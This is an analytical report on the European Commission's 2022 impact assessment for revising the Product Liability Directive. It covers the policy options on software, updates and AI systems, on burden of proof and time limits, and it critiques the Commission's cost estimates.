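# The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for the revised Product Liability Directive

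## The 1985 directive and the problems the Commission found

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. The European Union's common rules come from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), known as the Product Liability Directive. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own national laws. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, proposed a replacement. It gave its reasons in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), staff working document SWD(2022) 316 ("the assessment").

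Commission officials write an impact assessment before a major proposal. They describe a problem, estimate what would happen if the law stayed the same (the baseline), and compare the likely costs and benefits of different ways of changing it. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body inside the Commission, reviews the draft. The main question in the 2022 assessment was whether makers of software, AI systems and updates should pay for the harm their products cause even if nobody can show they were careless. The officials compared five options, three on what the law should cover and two on how claimants make their case.

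The directive requires the Commission to report on its application every five years. The fifth report, in 2018, was accompanied by the directive's first full evaluation. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) found that the directive worked on the whole, but that some of its concepts needed clarifying and that claimants struggled to prove their claims. An expert group on new technologies reported in 2019, and in October 2020 the European Parliament called for liability rules suited to the digital world. The Commission invited first comments on a revision in June and July 2021, held a public consultation from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022, and sent the draft assessment to the Board on 4 March 2022.

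### How the 1985 directive works

Article 1 reads in full: "The producer shall be liable for damage caused by a defect in his product." This is strict, or no-fault, liability, which applies even if the producer was not careless. In the preamble, the Council of the European Communities reasoned that only liability without fault shares the risks of modern production fairly. Most of the remaining articles define the terms in Article 1 and set out how a producer can avoid liability.

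The directive defines a product as any "movable", including one built into another movable or into a building, and also counts electricity as a product. A product is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court considers all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use could reasonably be expected, and when the producer put it into circulation, which is roughly when it left the factory for the market. The test concerns only safety, so a toaster that is safe but does not toast is a matter for sales law. A product does not become defective merely because a better one appears later.

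The 1985 directive defines "producer" broadly so that an injured person can easily find someone to sue. The term covers the manufacturer of the finished product, the makers of components and raw materials, any business that puts its own brand on the product, and whoever imports it into the EU. If nobody can identify the producer, the seller counts as the producer unless it names the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole sum from any one of them.

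The claimant must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. Damage means death, personal injury, or harm to property other than the defective product, provided the property was for private use and the loss exceeds EUR 500. The threshold was meant to keep small claims out of court, but member states interpret it differently. Someone with EUR 800 of property damage recovers all of it in most countries but only EUR 300 in Germany, France, Italy and a few others, where courts subtract the first EUR 500.

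Once the claimant has proved all this, the producer can still avoid liability by proving one of six defences, two of which matter for software. Under the later-defect defence, the producer shows that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. The development risk defence covers a defect that was there from the start but that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover. Member states may drop this defence. Finland and Luxembourg have dropped it entirely, and Spain, France and Hungary have dropped it for certain products, such as medicines or blood products.

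The directive also sets two time limits. A claimant must start proceedings within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. All rights under the directive end ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless the claimant has already sued, so an illness that first appears in year eleven gives no claim.

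People whom the directive does not help can usually claim under their own country's fault-based liability rules, which cover much more. The defendant can be anyone who did wrong, including a service provider or a careless user; the victim can be a business; and the time limits are generally much longer. In some countries, victims can also claim for purely financial loss or discrimination. But the victim has to prove someone's wrongful conduct, which the European Commission considers harder than proving a defect. That difficulty was the reason for adopting the directive in 1985.

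### The two problems

The Commission's assessment grouped the directive's shortcomings into two problems. The first was that certain products, businesses and kinds of damage fell outside strict liability. Software was the main example, but the directive also does not address firms that refurbish and resell products, and a consumer who orders directly from a manufacturer outside the EU may find no importer to sue. The second problem was that people struggled to win claims that the directive did cover. Proving a defect may be easy for a collapsed garden chair, but for a medicine it takes expertise that the producer has and the patient lacks. The ten-year limit and the EUR 500 threshold excluded further claims regardless of the evidence.

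It was unclear which software the 1985 directive covered, partly because of the word "movable". Austria and Belgium took it to mean only tangible things, and scholars had argued over it for decades. Industry groups also disagreed. In comments on the Commission's plans in 2021, the software association BSA said the directive covered only software already inside a physical product when that product went on the market, while the medical technology association MedTech Europe thought it also covered software supplied separately.

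The later-defect defence caused the other difficulty. It made sense when producers lost control of a product once they released it. But the maker of a connected car or a robotic lawnmower keeps control for years by sending updates. A bad update can make a safe machine dangerous, and so can the lack of an update if an attacker exploits a weakness the maker left open. In either case, the maker could argue that the defect arose after the product went into circulation. Eurosmart, which represents the digital security industry, said the defence made no-fault liability meaningless for connected products and AI systems.

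Together, these two problems can leave a victim with no one to hold liable. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, gave the example of a household robot that hurts someone after its owner downloads another company's software onto it. The robot's manufacturer can say that the defect came later, and the software company can say that software is not a product.

Software companies defended their position by saying that they cannot control how customers use their code, and that a hardware maker who has paid a victim can recover the money from them under contract. The European Commission replied that makers of other components seem to lack the same control, yet have been liable since 1985. Hardware makers reported that software suppliers often insist on contracts that exclude this repayment. If lack of control over use excused a software supplier, it would also excuse the maker of a brake cable.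 The reply about components is therefore stronger than the one about contracts, because it needs no evidence about bargaining power.

### What the court record could show

For the 2018 evaluation, a contractor had lawyers search for product liability cases across the member states. They found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, and claimants won 476 of them, about 60%. The European Commission warned that the true number of claims was higher. The French search, for instance, missed all first-instance judgments, and most disputes end in unpublished settlements.

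The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) on the draft assessment was "positive with reservations". One reservation also concerned the number of court cases, which officials had extrapolated from a Dutch database alone. The officials redid the estimate with data from five countries and arrived at 209 to 452 court cases a year across the EU, compared with 50 to 60 in the evaluation.

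The evaluation provides some evidence that proof is a problem for claimants, though it is rough. Among rejected claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and 21% because the claimant could not prove that it caused the damage, 53% together. The development risk defence accounted for only 4%. The 53% is hard to interpret. Some of those claimants presumably lost because the product was not defective, which is the right result. The figure also leaves out people who gave up when they learned the price of an expert report.

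Almost no recorded cases concern software. The evaluation found one case involving new technology, from Bulgaria. The claimant sought about EUR 800 for information lost when an external hard disk failed, but the court rejected the claim because the claimant had not proved that the information had been on the disk.

The Commission interpreted the scarcity of cases differently in 2018 and 2022. In 2018 it wrote that, for lack of concrete cases, any judgement on how well the directive handled new technology had to be "purely abstract", and it called for more evidence. Business associations went further and warned against regulating before anyone had shown a real problem; some of the products in question, such as fully autonomous systems, were not yet on sale. On that view, there was only one case because there was little harm. In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission treated the scarcity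 as a sign that the law was out of date. It argued that software suppliers were not subject to strict liability, and that this "may explain" why only one consumer had sued over software-related harm.

If the law excludes a kind of claim, lawyers do not bring it, and if nobody gets hurt, there is no claim to bring. An empty record is therefore consistent with both readings. The Bulgarian case does not help much either, because a hard disk is a movable under any definition. According to the assessment, the court accepted in principle that the claimant could recover for lost data, but the claim failed for lack of proof. The case therefore illustrates the second problem better than the first.

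The EU lacks injury statistics that might have shown whether the directive needed widening. Its injury database can record that someone fell off a ladder, but not whether the ladder was defective. On refurbished products, the Commission conceded that it had no evidence of victims going without compensation. Its case for widening the directive therefore rested on the wording of the law and on a forecast that, as cars and appliances become more automated, defects will cause more accidents and careless users will cause fewer. This is a reasonable argument for closing a gap in the law early, but it does not show that the gap had already left people without compensation.

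Cantarelli and Kramer (2023) reviewed the assessment for the European Parliament's research service and found its expertise solid and its analysis satisfactory overall, but noted a "considerable (and acknowledged) lack of data". The think tank ECIPE (2023) was harsher, urging legislators to slow the negotiations until policymakers had gathered more evidence on how the changes would affect businesses, insurers and courts.

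### Whom the Commission asked

Because it had so few cases to examine, the Commission relied heavily on consultation. The public questionnaire drew 291 responses, including 122 from individual EU citizens and 110 from companies and business associations. A contractor interviewed 80 people and organisations, among them producers, consumer groups, insurers and lawyers. The Commission also held two workshops for interested parties and one for member states. Only seven governments expressed a view at the member-state workshop, and all seven wanted the directive to cover software.

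Consumer and business respondents disagreed sharply. On average, 95% of consumer organisations, NGOs and citizens thought it was at least moderately difficult to prove a claim over complex products, including AI-enabled ones, compared with 38% of businesses. Similarly, 93% of the consumer side agreed that producers should be liable for failing to provide security updates, compared with 31% of businesses. Respondents chose to take part, and more than a third were from Germany, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly the two sides disagreed than of how large the problem is.

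The two camps were closer on software than those figures suggest. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022), which introduces the proposal, most respondents wanted it made clear that software is a product, though industry mostly preferred to do so through non-binding guidelines.

### The parallel work on AI liability

The European Commission originally planned to revise the directive as part of a single initiative that also covered liability for AI. *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021), the notice that opened the first round of comments, gave the department for the internal market the lead on product liability and the department for justice the lead on liability for AI. By September 2022, the Commission had split the initiative into two proposals, each with its own impact assessment.

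AI systems fell under both proposals, and the Board asked the officials to explain why that overlap did no harm. They answered that the two proposals dealt with different claims. If a cleaning robot injured a passer-by, a claim against the manufacturer over a defect in the robot or its AI software would come under the revised directive, and the passer-by would not need to prove fault. National fault-based law would cover a claim against the cleaning company for using the robot carelessly. It would also cover a claim by a job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software, because the directive does not compensate discrimination.

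The AI proposal covered claims of that kind. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) for it describes the difficulty as a "black box" effect, in which an AI system can be so opaque and autonomous that a victim cannot tell, or cannot afford to find out, whose conduct caused the harm. The Commission proposed giving victims access to documentation and letting courts presume certain facts unless the defendant disproved them. It postponed the question of a separate strict liability regime for especially risky uses of AI until a review five years later.

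The impact assessment did not adjust its five options to account for the AI proposal, because making fault easier to prove would add to strict liability, not replace it. It did rely on the proposal to cover harms that the directive would leave out, such as discrimination. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

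## Three options for software, updates and AI systems

Options 1a, 1b and 1c all extend strict liability to software, each covering more than the last. Option 1a covers only software that a physical product needs in order to work. Option 1b adds software that people buy or download separately, if it can injure someone or damage property. Option 1c adds software that can infringe fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

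### What each option would change

Under Option 1a, the maker of a connected product would be liable for the whole product, including software updates and any digital service the product needs to operate. A self-driving car, for example, may depend on a service that continuously supplies location data. If a failure in that service caused a crash, the victim could sue either the car maker or the service's provider, whom the law would treat like the maker of any other component.

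The maker would also be liable for harm caused by an unreasonable failure to provide a security update. The European Commission stressed that this would not create a duty to issue updates. Other EU laws, including a 2019 directive on the sale of goods, already impose such duties in some cases, and courts could use them to judge how much safety people are entitled to expect. Option 1a would not change the kinds of damage that can be compensated, although all the options would state explicitly that personal injury includes medically diagnosed psychological harm.

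Option 1b would make safety-relevant software a product in its own right. This would include add-on software, which a device does not need but which affects how it works, such as a new module that an owner downloads onto a household robot. It would also include standalone software that can cause harm by itself, such as medical device software. People could also claim compensation for material loss from damage to digital property, such as the cost of restoring deleted music or video files, but not for the distress of losing family photographs.

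Option 1c would add software with implications for fundamental rights, mainly certain AI systems. It would allow compensation for financial loss and emotional harm from discrimination, invasions of privacy and breaches of data protection law.

The three options treat refurbished goods in the same way. A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market would count as its producer, while the original maker would remain liable for its own contribution to a defect. Someone who only repairs a product for its owner would not count as a producer, because no new product reaches the market.

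For goods ordered directly from outside the EU, Option 1a would let the victim sue the maker's authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to act for the maker. If the maker had not appointed one, Options 1b and 1c would let the victim sue a fulfilment service provider, a business that stores, packs, addresses or dispatches goods for sellers. The European Commission acknowledged that this had no precedent. Its contractor tried repeatedly to interview such businesses, without success.

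### Five examples

The table applies the three options to five of the assessment's examples. "Yes" means the victim could bring a strict liability claim against whoever made the faulty product or software. The victim would still have to prove the claim, as under the 1985 directive.

| Example | Option 1a | Option 1b | Option 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker exploits an unpatched flaw in a machine's software, and the machine injures its user | Yes, if the failure to provide an update was unreasonable | As under 1a | As under 1a |
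| A household robot injures someone because of a defect in another company's add-on | No claim against the add-on's maker | Yes, against the add-on's maker; the robot's maker may have a defence | As under 1b |
| A heart-monitoring app on a smartwatch fails to raise an alarm, and the user suffers injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| A defective external hard drive wipes the files on a computer | Depends on the country | Yes, for material loss | As under 1b |
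| Biased recruitment software costs an applicant a job | No | No | Yes |

The 1985 directive already lets the machine's user claim compensation if the flaw was there when the machine went on the market. Option 1a matters for flaws that emerge later.

National property laws differ on the hard drive case. Some countries accept that files are property, while in others the victim can recover compensation only if the computer's disk is physically damaged. Option 1b would set one rule for the whole EU.

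The heart-monitoring app falls outside Option 1a because a smartwatch works without it. If a manufacturer built the same code into a watch designed to monitor the heart, the code would be a necessary component and Option 1a would cover it. The same error would cause the patient the same injury in both cases, so it is hard to see why the patient should have a strict liability claim in only one.

The robot case is more complicated because two companies are involved. Under Option 1b, both would in principle be liable for a defective add-on, but the robot's maker could still use the later-defect defence by showing that the add-on was outside its control. If the owner downloads a module from an unrelated company and the module makes the robot strike a visitor, the defence should succeed, because the robot's maker neither supplied nor approved the module. The visitor would then claim from the module's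 maker.

The defence would fail if the robot's maker had supplied the module itself. The Commission's legislative proposal also treated a manufacturer as controlling software that it authorises someone else to supply. The defence covers only defects that arise later, so it should not help if the robot was unsafe from the start, for instance because it let any module switch off its collision sensor.

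The European Commission wrote that the robot's maker would have this defence under Option 1b, "unlike under" Option 1a. Taken literally, that would make Option 1a harsher on the maker, who would have to pay for an unrelated party's faulty module. More probably, the officials were comparing add-ons with the software a robot needs, for which Option 1a removes the defence. On that reading, Option 1a leaves the visitor with nobody to hold strictly liable, the gap BEUC complained about.

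### The dispute over software as a product

The software industry's arguments are stronger when combined. Standalone software rarely injures anyone, as the engineering company Siemens pointed out and the European Commission accepted. When software does cause an injury, it is usually through a device whose maker is already strictly liable. The software supplier does not control how others use its code, so it need only be liable to that maker under their contract. Guidelines can remove any doubt that the directive covers software inside a device. On this view, the victim always has someone to sue and the law does not need to change.

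Companies also worried about how broad a new definition would be. Microsoft cited facial recognition in a bank and AI systems that produce credit ratings, where the service may matter more than the software and nobody suffers physical harm. The industry was more open to treating software as a product where it could cause harm, though some companies, including Google, thought guidelines could achieve this.

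Makers of cars, car parts and household appliances told the European Commission that it was unfair to hold only hardware producers strictly liable, because they could not control the safety of another company's update or of a phone app that a customer installs to operate an appliance. They argued that liability should fall on whoever is best able to reduce the risk. The consumer group BEUC agreed. It considered it essential to recognise software as a product in its own right, because consumers can buy it separately from suppliers whom the hardware maker does not control.

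The industry's argument is strongest for software that a manufacturer orders and installs, because the two companies have a contract. It fails for add-ons, such as a module the robot's owner found online, because the robot's maker has no contract with the company that supplied the module and so no contractual right to recover anything from it. The robot's maker can probably avoid liability to the victim anyway.

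The argument about control over use is even weaker, because whether a product is defective already depends on how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A supplier whose code ends up in a wholly unforeseeable machine could therefore contest liability on that ground, without an exemption for all software.

### Why guidance was not enough

The Commission had already tried to write guidelines. In 2018 it set up an expert group on liability and new technologies, and asked the group's branch on the 1985 directive to help draft them. The branch's members could not agree on what the directive meant, and the group never completed the guidelines. The members split over separately supplied software much as the industry groups had, and also disagreed about whether software developers were producers, how to treat updates, and how far courts could presume facts in a claimant's favour.

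The European Commission discarded guidance as an option but still assessed it in an annex because many businesses had asked for it. Officials reasoned that guidance would need broad agreement and could therefore interpret the existing Directive only narrowly. It could confirm that manufacturers are liable for software they install before sale, and that a security flaw present at that time can be a defect. But it could not make suppliers of software added after sale liable, or introduce new kinds of compensable damage or new defendants such as authorised representatives.

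The need for agreement is not a fully convincing reason on its own, since the Commission could have published its own interpretation over some members' objections. But guidelines do not bind courts, and if specialists cannot agree on whether "movable" includes software, a national court could reasonably reject the Commission's reading. Companies would then remain uncertain until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a suitable case. The failed attempt to agree is good evidence that the problem lay in the text and that only new legislation would settle it quickly.

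### What respondents supported

Support in the public consultation fell as the questions moved further from the physical product. Among respondents other than individual citizens, 78% (122 of 155) agreed that the directive should cover software that controls how a product works, and 66% agreed for updates and upgrades. Support was 56% for software supplied separately for use on a product and 55% for digital services that control a product. Fewer than half wanted the directive to cover data or information as such. Citizens answered simplified questions, and about 90% of them favoured compensation for damage from defective updates or from software and digital services that control a product.

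The 78% figure is better evidence for Option 1a than for Option 1b, because software that controls a product is often software that the product needs. Of the 122 who agreed, 70 were businesses. Only 37 businesses agreed about software supplied separately, which Option 1b adds.

The European Commission also asked organisations whether they wanted new legislation, and 94 of 168 said yes. Of these, 58 (only about a third of all who answered) wanted the law to treat software as a product in its own right, the main idea of Option 1b. The other 36 wanted it to cover software only as a component. Among businesses, 65% opposed any legislative change. Officials gave Options 1a and 1b the same score for industry support, which is hard to reconcile with these answers.

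The seven governments that spoke at the workshop for member states did not specify which kinds of software they wanted the directive to cover, but they generally agreed that it should not deal with risks to fundamental rights.

### Why the Commission chose Option 1b

The European Commission preferred Option 1b to Option 1a mainly on the principle that a business's liability for harm caused by something it puts into circulation should not depend on whether that thing is tangible. The Commission also wanted liability law to match safety law. EU rules already set safety requirements for medical device software, and the Commission had proposed similar requirements for AI systems and for separately sold safety components of machinery. Under Option 1a, a company could be legally required to make its software safe without being strictly liable when the software injured someone.

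Both are good reasons, and neither depends on the missing court cases. The Commission also claims that Option 1b would encourage companies to release safer software, which is plausible but less well supported. Officials did not estimate how much safer software would become. They counted more than a million software companies in Europe, and most of those companies' products could hardly injure anyone.

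Option 1c lost partly because of how officials scored it. They rated it less effective than Option 1b at adapting the law to digital products, even though it includes every measure in Option 1b, apparently because they had defined this objective to include avoiding overlap with data protection and discrimination law. They then marked Option 1c down for the same overlap under coherence with EU law. The scores therefore count the overlap twice, though it may well be a serious objection.

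The objection is mostly sound for privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to compensation from an organisation that mishandles their personal data. The European Commission's contractor found that in almost every scenario the victim could identify such an organisation. The exception it discussed was a baby monitor that a parent runs at home. If a security flaw lets strangers watch the video, the GDPR may not apply, because it exempts purely household use of data. BEUC wanted the directive to cover such cases. Industry replied that the parent could sue the camera's maker under national law, but the parent would then lose the advantage of strict liability.

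There is a similar gap for data that leaks from a person's own device. The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that researches and recommends changes to European law, points out in *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023) that the proposal compensated people for the loss or corruption of data but not for its leakage, and that the GDPR does not help if no organisation was processing the data. A narrow rule for these cases would have overlapped little with the GDPR. Option 1c was much broader, and officials did not assess a narrower version.

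Discrimination is harder to fit into product liability. When recruitment software rejects someone unfairly, the employer who chose and relied on it may be as responsible as its maker, which is one reason several respondents doubted that product liability was the right way to deal with discrimination. Consumer organisations did not ask for discrimination to be covered either. Insurers and businesses said that emotional harm is difficult to predict and therefore to insure. Defects are also defined in terms of safety, so courts would need some other standard to decide how much bias makes recruitment software defective.

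These are reasons against strict liability for discrimination, but they do not show that victims have an adequate alternative. The European Commission was relying on its AI liability proposal to help victims, but later withdrew it. That left victims with existing fault-based and anti-discrimination law, so this part of the case against Option 1c is weaker now than it was in 2022.

The European Law Institute suggested a compromise in which companies would be liable for harm caused by breaching their duties under product safety law. In its example, an AI credit-scoring system rejects unusually many creditworthy people, and bank staff do not understand its limits well enough to step in. If the developer fails to correct the problem as the AI Act requires, a customer who was wrongly refused credit and can prove causation could claim the financial loss. The institute noted that legislators could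 extend this liability to discrimination. Because the proposal requires a breach of duty, it is close to fault-based liability and avoids the main objection to Option 1c.

### How the proposal defined software

The Commission's proposal listed software as a product, without the qualifier "safety-relevant", and limited liability through its definition of damage. A credit-scoring program would therefore be a product, but a person wrongly refused credit because of it would have no claim, since the proposal covered only death, injury, damage to property and loss or corruption of data. The result is much the same as under Option 1b, but courts do not have to decide in advance which programs are relevant to safety.

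The European Law Institute strongly supported the inclusion of software but thought the boundaries were unclear. The proposal did not specify whether it covered other digital content that works much like software, and it did not mention software as a service, which customers use by subscription and which runs partly on the supplier's computers. The institute wanted the directive to include such services expressly, since a faulty program can cause the same harm when it is supplied by subscription. It also doubted that "substantial modification" would cover refurbished goods, because refurbishing a car, unlike tuning it, restores it to its original condition.

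In *Product Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep, Harta and Mazzone (2023) were more satisfied with the definition. They argued that it made the law more certain by ending the doubt over whether software was a product or a service. They noted that it left out source code and free and open-source software. They also supported making manufacturers liable for software defects that arise after sale, because manufacturers often still control the software then. They did not expect this to reduce innovation in general, though some prices might rise.

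Their main concern was how long a manufacturer would have to keep issuing updates to be safe from claims. The proposal set no period, so the general ten-year limit on liability would apply. According to Harta and Mazzone, makers of Android phones provided security updates for three to four years on average, and the Commission's proposal for a Cyber Resilience Act required them for at most five. A phone maker could therefore comply with cybersecurity law and still face a claim for not issuing an update in year eight. They wanted the periods aligned and asked legislators to clarify how courts should put a monetary value on lost data, which the proposal left open.

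## Two options on proof and time limits, and the estimated cost of all five

Under any of Options 1a to 1c, the victim would still have to prove the claim and sue in time. Options 2a and 2b address those obstacles, and both apply to every product, from medicines to software. The Commission intended to combine one of these with one of Options 1a to 1c.

### Option 2a: help for claimants

Under Option 2a, a court could order a producer to hand over technical information that the claimant needs, such as the clinical trial data for a drug or the data log of a self-driving car. The order would have to be proportionate and protect confidential information. Of the 24 member states for which the European Commission's contractor had data, all except the Czech Republic already had some disclosure rule. A claimant in Sweden can request any document, but a claimant in Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands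 or Poland has to name the specific one, which is difficult for somebody who has never seen the company's files.

Courts would also presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if the product did not comply with safety standards, if it clearly malfunctioned, or if its technical complexity made proof disproportionately difficult. These presumptions would be rebuttable, so the producer could still win by disproving the presumed fact.

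The EU's Court of Justice had already let national courts do much of this. In 2015 it ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective because it came from the same production series as one with a proven defect. In a 2017 case, a patient had developed multiple sclerosis soon after being vaccinated and had no family history of the disease. The Court accepted that national judges may infer a causal link from strong facts of this kind, even without conclusive evidence. Option 2a would turn what some courts may do into a common rule.

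Option 2a would keep the development risk defence but narrow it. Under the 1985 directive, a court asks whether the defect could have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went into circulation. Option 2a would move that date forward for as long as the maker keeps control of the product. If a company sells a robot in 2020, researchers describe a new kind of flaw in 2022, and the company updates the robot's software in 2023, the court would ask whether the flaw was discoverable in 2023.

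Option 2a would also abolish the EUR 500 threshold for property damage. The Romanian authorities pointed out that a single threshold excludes more claims in countries where goods are cheaper. In 2020, consumer prices were 141% of the EU average in Denmark and 55% in Romania.

Finally, the ten-year limit would rise to 15 years, but only for latent personal injury, which appears long after its cause. In a case about Swiss asbestos victims, the European Court of Human Rights had held that a ten-year limit could deprive people of any chance to claim for diseases that doctors cannot diagnose until much later. Five more years would help some patients, but asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. BEUC wanted 20 years and a French patients' group wanted no limit at all. Officials settled on 15 as a compromise with industry and insurers, who opposed any change.

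### Option 2b: reversing the burden of proof

Option 2b would make the producer prove that its product was not defective. The European Commission was inconsistent about who would have to prove whether the product caused the harm. It put this burden on the producer when describing the option, but in its analysis of the effects on consumers, it required the claimant to prove causation first. The difference matters a great deal for medicines, where the cause of an illness may be the main dispute.

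The option would also remove the development risk defence, extend the ten-year limit to 15 years for all personal injuries, and give victims five years instead of three to start proceedings. Like Option 2a, it would abolish the EUR 500 threshold.

The two options differ most when nobody can find out what went wrong. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a cyclist and a fire destroys the car's data log. Under the 1985 rules, the cyclist might well lose for lack of proof. Under Option 2a, the result depends on whether the court accepts that the car clearly malfunctioned or that proof is disproportionately difficult. Under Option 2b, the cyclist wins unless the manufacturer proves that the car was not defective.

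BEUC wanted the reversal, especially for complex products, because it thought the Court of Justice's rulings had not helped consumers enough. At a workshop in December 2021, consumer and patient groups added that common rules on presumptions would be inadequate. A French association for victims of medicines pointed out that a presumption does not make an expert report cheaper. This is a good objection to the complexity condition in particular, because a claimant may need an expert to show that the product is too complex to explain. On the development risk defence, consumer groups argued that a producer can reduce and insure against unknown risks better than an individual patient can.

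Industry argued that because strict liability makes producers liable even when they have not been careless, claimants should at least have to prove that the product was defective. The pharmaceutical federation EFPIA feared frivolous and abusive claims, and the insurers' federation Insurance Europe said that removing the development risk defence would deter innovation. Business groups also argued that national courts could already ease the burden of proof where necessary.

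The 2018 evaluation found that dropping the development risk defence had little effect on the number of cases in a country, so removing it might neither help many victims nor cause a large rise in claims. But according to the evaluation, the defence also helped keep insurance costs stable.

The European Commission relied partly on the public consultation to assess reversing the burden of proof, and found "considerably less" support for this than for disclosure and presumptions (Option 2a). The gap was smaller than that suggests. A reversal was ranked first or second by 62 organisations, compared with 67 for disclosure and presumptions. The Commission reported the 67 as 75% because it counted only the 89 organisations that wanted new legislation, but it measured support for a reversal against all 168. Only nine organisations ranked a reversal first, however, which does suggest that few respondents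 saw it as the best solution.

Officials rated Option 2b less effective than Option 2a even at easing the burden of proof. As with Option 1c, the rating resulted from how the objective was defined. The objective included a "fair balance" between producers and consumers, which officials thought reversing the burden would upset.

### Why AI did not get its own rules on proof

Several NGOs wanted stricter liability rules for AI systems, and a French patients' group wanted them for medicines. The European Commission considered easing the burden of proof only for such products but rejected the idea early. It argued that a toothbrush with AI features is not complex enough to justify special treatment, while a chemical or an industrial machine may be very hard to investigate even if it contains no AI. In the consultation, 77% of respondents said that technical complexity in general made proof difficult,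 and 77% said the same of AI-enabled products.

The reasoning is sound, because the claimant's difficulty comes from not being able to see how the product works, whatever technology it uses. The drawback of a general rule is that judges must decide case by case whether proof is "disproportionately difficult", whereas lawyers could have argued about the meaning of "AI system" once and settled it. Officials acknowledged that legislators would have to trade off clear conditions against flexibility for the courts.

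### The estimates for the five options

The table shows the European Commission's estimates of how much each option would add to the baseline, in millions of euros a year.

| Option | Compensation to victims | Insurance premiums | Legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.07–14.47 | 1.21–2.41 | 0.41–1.02 |
| 1b | 0.15–22.13 | 4.35–8.69 | 1.12–2.75 |
| 1c | 0.17–47.70 | 6.55–13.10 | 1.83–4.50 |
| 2a | 0.20–43.54 | 14.35–28.71 | 0.41–1.02 |
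| 2b | 0.99–217.70 | 41.73–83.46 | 6.90–16.96 |

Subtracting the costs in the other two columns from the benefit in the first does not give an option's net value, because compensation mostly moves a loss from the victim to the producer or its insurer. Officials also did not estimate the gain that would matter most to society, which is fewer accidents because companies make safer products.

At both ends of the ranges, Option 2b delivers more compensation than Option 2a for each euro of insurance and legal costs. At the upper end, it delivers about EUR 2.20, against EUR 1.50 for Option 2a. Officials nevertheless scored Option 2b lower on efficiency. Their case against it depends on industry's claim that it would harm innovation, and they did not quantify that harm.

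### Rebuilding the figures for Option 1b

The assumptions in Annex 4 are detailed enough to reproduce the estimates for Option 1b. For insurance, officials started with the EUR 33.38 billion that companies in the EU paid for product liability cover in 2021. They attributed 1–2% of this, EUR 334–668 million, to strict liability. They then assumed a rise in premiums for each affected group and weighted it by the group's share of industry. Software makers, for example, would pay 10% more and make up 10% of the industry, which adds 1% to the total. Together, the groups add 1.302%, or EUR 4.35–8.69 million.

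The upper compensation figure starts from 3,617 cases a year, 452 in court and 3,165 outside it. Claimants win 60% of these cases. Deaths account for 20% of cases, injuries for 40% and property damage for 40%. The highest payments in the officials' range are EUR 1.5 million for a death, EUR 700,000 for an injury and EUR 25,000 for property damage. If every successful claim received these amounts, producers and insurers would already be paying victims about EUR 1,280 million a year. The assumed increases in cases add EUR 22.13 million. The lower figure uses fewer cases and the lowest payment for each, such as EUR 20,000 for a death, and starts from less than EUR 6 million. Real payments vary, so neither figure is a realistic forecast.

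The next table divides the upper estimates for Option 1b, in millions of euros a year, by the type of business that would face the claims or pay the premiums. The breakdown is calculated from the assumptions in Annex 4; the Commission did not publish it.

| Business | Extra compensation | Extra premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers | 1.91 | 6.68 |
| Makers of electronic devices | 0.52 | 1.60 |
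| Refurbishers and remanufacturers | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Authorised representatives and fulfilment service providers | 19.32 | 0.01 |
| Total | 22.13 | 8.69 |

Goods ordered directly from outside the EU account for 87% of the extra compensation, and software for about 9%. The gap arises because officials applied the assumed rise for software makers to a tenth of all cases, software's share of the industry, but applied the rise for authorised representatives and fulfilment service providers to every case in the EU.

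The insurance calculation instead treats these businesses as 0.02% of industry. As a result, claims against them are estimated to grow by EUR 19.3 million, while their premiums grow by about EUR 13,000. No insurer would sell cover on those terms, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

By the same arithmetic, moving from Option 1a to Option 1b, which makes safety-relevant software a product in its own right, adds about EUR 0.6 million to the upper compensation estimate for software makers and EUR 4.7 million to their upper premium estimate. The assumed increases are largely guesses, and the amounts are tiny for so large an industry, so it matters little that the change looks like poor value on these numbers alone. The principle behind Option 1b is a much better reason for choosing it.

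The estimates for Options 1c and 2a also have problems. The published range for Option 1c does not follow from the assumptions printed in Annex 4, which include a 15% rise in injury cases involving electronic devices and a 25% rise in property cases. Swapping those two percentages produces the published range. The calculation also has no category for discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it appears to value many of these as personal injuries, at up to EUR 700,000 each.

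Removing the threshold and extending the time limit account for EUR 25.6 million of Option 2a's estimated cost of EUR 43.54 million. The threshold blocked only property claims below EUR 500, so nearly all of the EUR 25.6 million would have to come from latent injuries, which officials described as very rare.

### Two totals for the preferred option

The Commission chose Option 1b with Option 2a and wrote that their costs and benefits would be cumulative. The table in the main text is labelled with both options but repeats the figures for Option 1b alone. Annex 3 gives the actual sums, which are EUR 0.34–65.67 million in compensation, EUR 18.70–37.40 million in insurance and EUR 1.53–3.77 million in legal costs. The main text therefore leaves out about two-thirds of the upper compensation figure and three-quarters of the insurance cost. In the executive summary, the Commission gave correct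 figures for each option but did not add them up.

The correct totals are still hard to interpret because the ranges for what insurers collect and what victims receive come from separate sets of assumptions that nobody reconciled. At the lower end, insurers collect an extra EUR 18.70 million and victims receive EUR 0.34 million. At the upper end, insurers collect an extra EUR 37.40 million and victims receive EUR 65.67 million. Officials assumed that insurers' net income would stay the same, but insurers would make a large profit in the first case and probably lose money in the second.

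### What the Board's review changed

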